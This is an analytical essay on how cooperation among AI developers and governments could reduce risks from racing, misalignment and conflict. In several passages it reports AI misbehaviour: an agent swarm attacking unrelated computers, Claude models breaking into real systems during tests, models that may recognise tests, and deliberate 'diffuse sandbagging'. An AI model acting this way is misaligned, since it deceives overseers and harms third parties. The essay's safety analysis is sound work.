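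The incidents of 2026 suggest that the models in use are much less dangerous than their successors could be. Amodei describes one in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. If that is right, waiting before building the next generation is safer than the number of incidents alone would suggest.

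### Sharing findings without sharing blind spots

Suppose three developers' models have the same hidden flaw, and each developer independently has a 0.4 chance of finding it. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. If they share their findings, all three can fix the flaw once one of them finds it. If they don't, each has only a 0.4 chance of learning about the flaw in its own model, and the chance that all three find it is 0.064.

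Developers are more likely to find a flaw if they search in different ways. If three developers all use the same method, and it has a 0.4 chance of finding the flaw, their combined chance is still 0.4 because they all miss it when the method does. Even switching to a better method can lower the combined chance if everyone does it. Three independent methods that find the flaw with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have a combined chance of 0.81, but if all three developers switch to the best one, the chance falls to 0.6. They do better to share results while continuing to use different methods.

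Models can also fail together. Bostrom points out that if developers build on the same code and algorithms, their systems may all contain the same control flaw. If rival AIs are near copies, there is also less reason to hope, as some people do, that having many of them would keep each one in check.

Shared suppliers create a similar problem, because one supplier's mistake can affect several developers that rely on it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests and told Claude that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

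The same investigation also shows that merely preparing to share evidence can help. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. Its staff found the fourth after assembling another set of transcripts for METR and realising that the first search had missed that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

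Developers can share safety work by publishing it, without needing an agreement. Amodei calls this part of a "race to the top", in which companies adopt one another's safety methods and compete to be known for responsible practices. Recruitment helps these practices spread. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and Amodei finds that those companies then take much more interest in those practices.

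Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects to its side effect. Amodei concedes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, does not think the influence justifies the acceleration.

### What openness does to a race

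Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, as long as it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. Sharing code and scientific ideas is riskier because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the frontier. The leader then can't pause without losing its place, and it can't easily accept a safety measure that makes its AI much slower, even temporarily.

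A larger group is also more likely to include someone reckless. If each developer has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% among three developers and 65% among ten.

This seems to contradict Gan's result that companies slow down voluntarily if they all publish their capability findings at once. But Gan assumes three equally careful companies and no new entrants, whereas Bostrom worries about the least careful member of a large and growing group. Published findings would also reach outsiders, so Bostrom's concern seems more serious. Companies that had accepted a common rule could avoid some of the danger by sharing capability findings only with each other.

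Bostrom thinks openness has smaller downsides many years before the transition, because ideas published that early would probably have spread by then anyway. But a developer that plans to become secretive later can't use its present openness as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI.

Safety work that also makes models more useful can speed up capabilities. By Gan's figures, if a shared technique lowers the hazard by 8% but brings later models forward by a month, the harm roughly cancels the benefit. Training methods are harder to judge, but incident reports, descriptions of dangerous behaviour and tests for it should usually be well worth sharing, because they reveal little about how to build a stronger model.

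### When rivals test one another's models

Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability. If a model can't write working code, its developer soon finds out, but a hidden flaw in its alignment may cause no trouble for a long time. Outsiders are therefore especially useful for checking safety, and rivals have the advantage of knowing how such models work.

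OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies used simulated situations to examine misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and neither found a seriously misaligned one, Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would often help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* adds that OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Anthropic published this result even though it favored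 a competitor, which suggests that rivals can test each other without using the results to promote themselves.

The joint safety tests by Anthropic and OpenAI had narrow aims. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, the companies tested publicly available models through developer interfaces, with some safety filters relaxed. They wanted to see what the models might do if given the opportunity, and did not try to recreate real-world conditions. eWeek reports that OpenAI said the tests were not full threat models, and Anthropic called the science of alignment evaluation "new and far from mature". Testing models after release is also too late to prevent accidents inside the company during development.

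A later exercise came closer to that problem, but used an outside evaluator instead of rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, joined by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. Competitors may find it easier to show sensitive material to METR than to each other. However, if the whole industry relied on one evaluator, it would share that evaluator's blind spots, so this kind of assessment works best alongside tests by rivals.

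A second examiner can also show that the first has misunderstood a result. Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they noticed they were being tested. If the models noticed, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

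### Moving computing power and staff to safety

Companies underfund safety research partly because their rivals receive much of the benefit. Suppose a project costs one company 10 and, once published, is worth 6 to each of three companies, including the one that funded it. A company that pays for it alone loses 4. If each company pays for one such project, each spends 10 and gets back 18. An agreement to contribute can therefore benefit all three even if none would fund a project alone. Bostrom adds that outside researchers may be more willing than developers to work on safety, because they have less to gain from capabilities.

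A speed limit would make it easier for companies to contribute computing power to safety research. In the version of Gan's common rule that allows at most a year of delay, each company's capability research falls from 50% of its computing power to 7.7%. Gan assigns the freed computing power to serving customers. If a quarter of it went to safety research instead, safety's share would rise from 5% to about 16%. Safety research would then be about 1.8 times as fast, if it follows the square-root rule that Gan applies to capability research.

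Companies have already made smaller shifts of this kind without an agreement. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after several incidents in which models misbehaved.

Experienced researchers may be harder to find than chips, since AI systems are still worse than they are at choosing what to work on. Developers hope that AI will eventually do much of the alignment research, but then they will have to trust the systems doing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "diffuse sandbagging" as a threat, meaning that a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. A developer that gave such a model a hundred times as much computing power might get a great deal of alignment research that was subtly wrong.

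### If alignment is easy, hard or nearly impossible

How much cooperation helps depends on how difficult alignment is. The table below gives a simple illustration, based on the assumption that researchers have the same chance of solving alignment in each year of work. It compares a race that leaves them one year with a slower pace that leaves them three. The two extra years are the upper end of Amodei's range.

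| Difficulty | Chance of a solution each year | After one year | After three years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 10 points |
| Hard | 30% | 30% | 66% | 36 points |
| Nearly impossible | 2% | 2% | 6% | 4 points |

Extra time helps most if alignment is moderately hard. If it is easy, racing developers will probably solve it anyway, and delay also has downsides. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of people die each year, which is a reason not to wait if one cares mainly about people now alive and expects superintelligence to save many of them. Even so, raising the chance of solving alignment by ten percentage points could be worth a great deal if failure would be catastrophic.

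The middle case also helps explain why Amodei and Lifland disagree. Two more years roughly double the chance of success, which fits Amodei's claim that they could greatly reduce the risk. But a one-third chance of failure remains, and reducing it to 1% would take about 13 years in all. Lifland wants the risk to be very small, and so expects that a slowdown would need to last many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement. In the second essay, Amodei also describes very small risks as achievable, but says little about international coordination. Lifland infers from this that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough.

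If alignment is nearly impossible, slowing the race somewhat would not change the outcome much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver should stop because slowing to 50 is not enough. Amodei calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Its rivals could still carry on, so in this case cooperation would be valuable mainly as a way for developers to stop together.

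Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks very good to someone who thinks alignment problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, while someone who thinks they are much harder than that will see a grim outlook for everyone. People who agree about Anthropic's conduct can therefore still disagree about whether it is doing enough.

### Can present methods tell which case is true?

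Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 was a serious attempt to measure the danger from its own models. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic based this on a chain of claims: its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, the expected harm from known misalignment was low, undetected misalignment that was both severe and pervasive was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. It conceded that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grew.

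Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

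This was a fairly lightweight review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. With more access, the reviewers might have found stronger evidence of safety, or more problems.

If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that reassurance disappears as its abilities grow. In its review of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. This argument was weaker by November 2026. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much greater access, METR again judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

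Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence when a model might recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to be trustworthy or to behave well only when observed. If a trustworthy model passes 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one passes 80% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence that the model is trustworthy from 50% to only 54%. If an untrustworthy model passed 10% of the time, a pass would raise it to 90%. Developers could therefore learn more from better tests than from many more passes on the current ones.

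Cotra observes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks. So a developer can't judge from its models' scores whether alignment is easy or hard. OpenAI's Pachocki, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes developers will voluntarily slow down until they have shared safety standards, but with present tests, a model could meet such a standard without being safe.

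## How could cooperation reduce the risk of conflict?

Even an AI system that does what its owner wants could lead to a war, because other states may fear what its owner will do with it. This danger begins before the system exists, since a state that expects its rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack while it still can. Later, several very capable systems in use at once may fail to settle disputes with one another, even if each does what its builders want.

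### Why a state might strike first

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some way to divide them that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a division.

Suppose two countries share wealth that yields 10 a year. They value each year 10% less than the one before, so the whole future is worth 100 today. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning everything, and the war costs each 20. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, while splitting the wealth evenly forever is worth 50.

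Suppose that country A will have superintelligence next year and will then be unbeatable. A could then take everything, so any promise it makes now about later years depends on its goodwill. The most A can reliably give country B is all of this year's wealth, worth 10. B gets 30 from fighting and 10 from waiting, so it attacks. Both countries would prefer a deal that gave B half of the future, but B can't be sure A would keep it.

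B could fear A's rise without thinking that A is cruel or will ever attack. Fearon explains that the weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept later. German leaders ran serious risks of war in 1914 partly because Russia's military power was growing. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but would have had little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war on its own, but thinks it may have made Germany more willing to risk one.

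In the example, B would wait if war did it more than 40 worth of damage, as a nuclear war might, or if it were unsure enough about the future. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that America's rivals may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one against them. If B thinks each of these is 70% likely, given that the earlier ones are true, it would see about a 34% chance of losing everything. If it otherwise keeps its half, waiting is worth about 35, slightly more than fighting.

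A could also give up some of its future strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which made the rivals less tempted to attack. Developers could similarly accept a common limit on the speed of development or share some of their capabilities. A speed limit could therefore reduce the risk of war as well as the risk of accidents.

Promises alone are much weaker. Patell and Guest note that the penalty for breaking one would have to exceed everything an aggressive government could gain from its advantage, and a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial once AI has transformed the economy. The leaders who make the promise may also leave office, or change their minds once they have overwhelming power. Patell and Guest suggest combining many partial measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules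 that American models follow. They think the United States might also need technical breakthroughs to make its restraint credible if it were certain to gain overwhelming power.

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states hide information about their strength. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake without revealing how it planned to win. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to AI, noting that satellite images help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but don't reveal which algorithms run inside it. Openness would probably reduce the risk of war, but it could also alarm a rival that had not realised how far behind it was.

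### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can prevent a bid for dominance without trusting each other. Each would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to dominate the others or escape human control. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

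A state would start by spying on the project. It could then have insiders or hackers quietly sabotage a model's training, openly attack the data centre's cooling or power systems, or finally fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this kind of deterrence already exists, because large AI projects are easy to attack. Above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long.

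Nuclear deterrence works because the victim of an attack can strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this with a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and D the damage to the attacker if it doesn't. Ignoring the attacker's losses from the strike itself, the attacker expects to gain only if the prize is worth more than (1 − π)D/π. If D is 100, the prize must exceed 100 when the strike has a 50% chance of success, and 900 when it has a 10% chance. But the paper argues that nobody could strike back at a country that had built and controlled AGI, because that country would dominate in every domain.

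To stop the project, a rival would have to sabotage it before it succeeds. The fast progress in Davidson's curves takes only months and needs no new chips, so the data centres might look much the same from outside the whole time. A rival could notice too late, and if it knew this, it might attack early, on weak evidence.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stable deterrence requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Better computer security could prevent that sabotage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence will depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which is dangerously unstable. This problem may grow, because developers already have good reason to improve their security to keep criminals and spies from stealing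 their models.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would have to work to maintain deterrence. They want states to make clear which acts would bring which responses, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Rivals would have to cooperate on most of this, so deterrence can lead to negotiation as well as substitute for it.

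### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind calls for the United States to race to superintelligence, but argue that they are reasons not to race. Some Americans want their government to build superintelligence first, in a national effort like the Manhattan Project that produced the atomic bomb. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival.

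A rival that understands the stakes may attack a state's AI project. The state could avoid this only if the rival was unaware of the danger, if the state could hide its project, or if the rival expected to win the race itself. In the first case, the state has no need to race. The second is unlikely because a project of this size is very hard to hide. In the third, the rival must be so close behind that the state has no time for safety.

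A state that avoids war could still lose control of its system, and a system able to defeat any army could also defeat the state that owns it. Gaining such a large lead probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if the system obeys, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow the democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better at any p.

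The 11% threshold is low because it assumes that racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would cooperate. A government might also race for a gradual economic advantage, which doesn't depend on any of the assumptions that Katzke and Futerman criticise. Some rulers might even welcome the concentration of power at home.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

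*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two self-interested countries would stop racing. In the model, each country either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. The winner's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if that country raced, and no chance if it paused.

A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. When W = 1, the loser of a safe race gets 0, so C is how much worse a catastrophe is than losing safely. Racing also improves a country's odds of winning. In one case studied, a country that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

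The table below applies their formulas to that case, with W = 1. It gives one country's expected payoff at three values of C.

| Choices | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is below 1.6, each country does better to race whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does best to copy the other, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each does better to pause even if its rival races. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning (W = 0.7), these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Promises to share the gains could therefore make a moratorium easier to reach, if the loser believed them.

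A country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader then prefers to pause even if its rival races, but the rival prefers to race whatever the leader does, because racing gives it the best chance of catching up.

Whether leaders race depends heavily on how they compare defeat with catastrophe. A leader who thinks the two are equally bad has C = 0 and will race. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The model also assumes that if both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but without any risk. A real pause that left some danger would be worth less.

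Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. But creating an institute is much easier for a government than giving up a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as still proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### What if the rival cheats?

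Supporters of racing can object that a rival will not keep its word. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point against a voluntary moratorium, which would forbid abilities that armed forces want, such as hacking and autonomous operation. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work. Other countries could not punish a cheater later, as they can under an ordinary treaty, if cheating had given it a decisive strategic advantage.

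The winner might then use its victory badly. Katzke and Futerman report that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Amodei both argued in 2024 that democracies should seek military superiority through AI, because an authoritarian state might otherwise achieve it first. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected on similar grounds to a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

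Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing makes sense. American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if the United States builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, they will go ahead. They would stop if an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%. Even an imperfect agreement could do this if verification was good enough to make secret work unlikely.

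*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China doesn't yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If that's right, an American rush to get there might provoke China to compete. An American lead also might not last, since China would keep up if its spies could steal the results. If they couldn't, China would have more reason to attack.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have once tried to put a decisive weapon under joint control before it spread. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control uranium mines and every dangerous stage of atomic production, and its inspectors could enter any country. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge. Countries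 that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, then discussing controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. Each order left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up building a bomb while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have to disarm before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret.

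In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The order of steps was one problem, and another was that neither government behaved as if it expected a deal. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and the United States tested bombs in the Pacific less than three weeks after Baruch's speech.

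Cooperation is easier in some ways before anyone has superintelligence, because nobody would have to give up an existing arsenal while a rival kept its options open. A country that cheated by building it would also endanger itself. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and calculations put the risk below that. Current estimates of the danger from superintelligence are often thousands of times higher.

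Inspection looks harder for AI, though, because companies use AI chips to serve millions of customers, while there were few uranium mines and reactors in 1946. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but this seems doubtful in 2026 because developers use much the same kinds of models for AI research and for commercial products. Negotiators may also have much less time than the three years between Baruch's speech and the Soviet bomb.

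The failure of the plan did not lead to a preventive war. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to prevent its rise, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did neither. Leaders may therefore be more reluctant to attack than a simple calculation implies. But a few atomic bombs did not make the United States unbeatable, so the temptation to attack was weaker than it might be with superintelligence.

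### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have taken some smaller steps. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

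Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this.

The incident channel could be useful even if the countries don't trust each other. If a swarm of American AI agents went astray, as OpenAI's did, and attacked Chinese computers, China might think the attack was deliberate. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, especially if China could check it. But the channel wouldn't help with the commitment problem, because it doesn't stop either country from pursuing a decisive advantage. "Joint guardrails" might help with that if they eventually included a limit that both countries could verify.

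### When AI systems bargain with each other

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that very capable AI systems acting for different countries or companies could fight each other after a peaceful transition, even if each system was aligned with its developer. The American and Soviet governments both thought nuclear war would be a disaster, yet they came close to it during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Torges doubts that greater intelligence would have guaranteed a peaceful outcome.

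Bargaining can fail because there are many reasonable ways to divide something. For example, two AI systems might be bargaining over territory. The first thinks shares should reflect what each side has invested, and offers the second 30%. The second thinks an even split is fair, and has committed to refusing anything less so that nobody can exploit it. If refusal means war, they fight, even though both would have preferred either division to war. Conflict could also arise if they start with different beliefs about each other and one mistakes the other's serious threat for a bluff.

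Torges thinks such mismatches are more likely when developers train their systems separately, and cites evidence from people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Western university students offer 42–48% on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies range from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find that people cooperate less across cultures than within one. Torges considers this weak evidence, because the players may have distrusted strangers. AI systems trained on similar text might differ less than these societies, but even systems trained in the same way can end up with incompatible rules for bargaining.

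If this problem were left to future AI systems, they would first have to bargain over which bargaining rule to use, because any common rule will favour one of them. Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to agree on a rule because they can't easily tell which one would benefit their own system, but they can see that a conflict would be terrible for everyone. Bostrom's case for agreeing early to share the gains relies on the same kind of ignorance.

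Torges describes two ways for developers to prevent such conflict.

- **Separate, compatible systems.** Developers could agree on parts of the training, on instructions for the people who supervise it, or on a procedure for settling high-stakes disputes. They could also let their systems bargain with each other in tests before release. Such an agreement would largely enforce itself, because a developer that changed its own system's rules would make conflict more likely for itself too.
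- **One joint system.** If all developers built a single system together, there would be no rival systems to bargain with each other. This would also end the race between them, and would be harder to back out of. But they would have to agree on whose goals the system served and run a shared organisation.

Torges tends to think a joint system would be better for the world, but expects compatible systems to appeal more to developers because they cost less. A small group of private developers who cared strongly about the long-term stakes might be an exception. Torges knows of no case of organisations merging or building a single system just to solve a coordination problem, but they often agree on standards. If a joint system had a hidden flaw, there would also be no independent system to keep it in check. Compatible systems reduce this risk, and could keep that advantage if developers standardised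 little more than how the systems bargain.

Developers may not even choose compatible rules. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choices, just as someone can buy a concert ticket for the same night as a friend who already has one. But in a close race, two developers may each commit to a rule before seeing what the other has chosen.

### Would capable systems avoid conflict unaided?

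Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* examines in detail the more hopeful view that very capable AI systems might be much better than people at proving that they will keep a promise. A system could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival was satisfied. Two systems could also jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. In the earlier example, A could then promise B half of the future and show that its AI would keep the promise, so B would have no reason to attack.

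Clifton explains that systems might become able to start a destructive conflict before they can do any of this. Early in the transition, a developer might also hesitate to spend time making its system easier to inspect, for fear of falling behind. Later systems might be too complex for anyone to verify what they would do. A faster transition could shorten the early, dangerous period, but it would increase the pressure to neglect transparency during it.

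Being able to prove sincerity doesn't prevent every conflict either. Suppose two systems each commit to accepting no less than 60% of something before learning what the other has done. Even if both commitments are fully credible, they can't both be met. Clifton also warns that making commitments somewhat more credible could increase the harm from conflict, because it would also make threats more useful.

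Some systems might accept losses to themselves in order to hurt others. Developers may produce such spiteful systems if they select for beating opponents rather than for absolute performance, much as evolution may have produced spite in animals. A developer could look for training environments that select in this way and remove them without cooperating with others. For clashing commitments, Clifton suggests a fallback in which systems with incompatible demands try to settle the matter through another bargaining process. This works only if both systems have the fallback, so their developers would need to agree on it in advance.

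## Who should decide how computing power and the first very capable systems are used?

Even if developers solve alignment and avoid a war, somebody still has to choose what the first very capable systems will do. A few companies now make these choices. They divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety, and decide what work their best systems do and who else may use them.

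### Computing power, tasks and access

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Moving 1% of that to another use would redirect about $100 million. Outsiders know little about how companies divide this spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures regularly and includes a snapshot of the company's own. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

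A joint slowdown could greatly change how AI companies divide their computing power. In a hypothetical example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and customers get 51%.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking chips for extra safety research from current customer services with taking them from capability research. Only the second delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better services. If customers would gain a great deal from the finished technology, they lose more by waiting, and it is better to take chips only from current services. Otherwise, it is worth taking some from capability research too. In Gan's baseline, safety research using chips taken from customers lowers the chance of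 catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if development at full speed is less dangerous.

Gan assumes that a regulator has already limited how much service customers may lose and how long a capability may be delayed. Setting those limits means judging how much some people should give up to make others safer, and many of the people at risk are not customers of any AI company.

Companies also choose what their best systems work on. The same system could look for flaws in alignment methods, design drugs, break into an enemy's computers or build its own successor. Anthropic already uses Claude heavily to build its successors, and counts it as "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Supervising AI workers also takes computing power, and OpenAI puts the compute overhead of its new safety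 monitoring at about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

The third choice is who gets access. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep their strongest future models for internal use, according to an Axios report summarised in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026). This would protect the public from misuse, but each company would then have abilities that nobody outside could use or observe. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives this as a reason not to count serving customers towards a limit on capability work, because outside access spreads both power and information about what models can do.

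### Legitimacy and prudence

A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have a say in it, under rules they could accept. It is prudent if the people making it have enough time and knowledge, and can reverse it if it goes badly. A town that votes overnight to switch to an untested well has made a legitimate but imprudent decision. Engineers who test the well for a year and keep the old supply ready are being prudent, but their decision isn't legitimate if they never tell the residents.

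Racing makes it harder for developers to be prudent. A developer with a short lead has little time to study a new model before using it. It will also hesitate to reverse a mistake, because customers may leave if it withdraws a model.

Racing also leaves little time to consult anyone. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a February interview about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. Amodei suggested that representative governments could contribute to it, but said he would not arrange this today "because the legislative process is so slow".

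Even if the public has time to agree, its agreement may not be free. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a "super-persuader", an AI system that can talk almost anyone into almost any deal. People's consent would mean very little. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal. Someone would have to choose the guardian, which is a reason to settle the rules before such systems exist.

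### What should people want from the transition?

Bostrom and colleagues ask, without defending any one political theory, how the prospect of superintelligence should shift people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. For example, someone who cares a little about poor strangers and someone who cares a lot should both favour helping them more if help becomes almost free.

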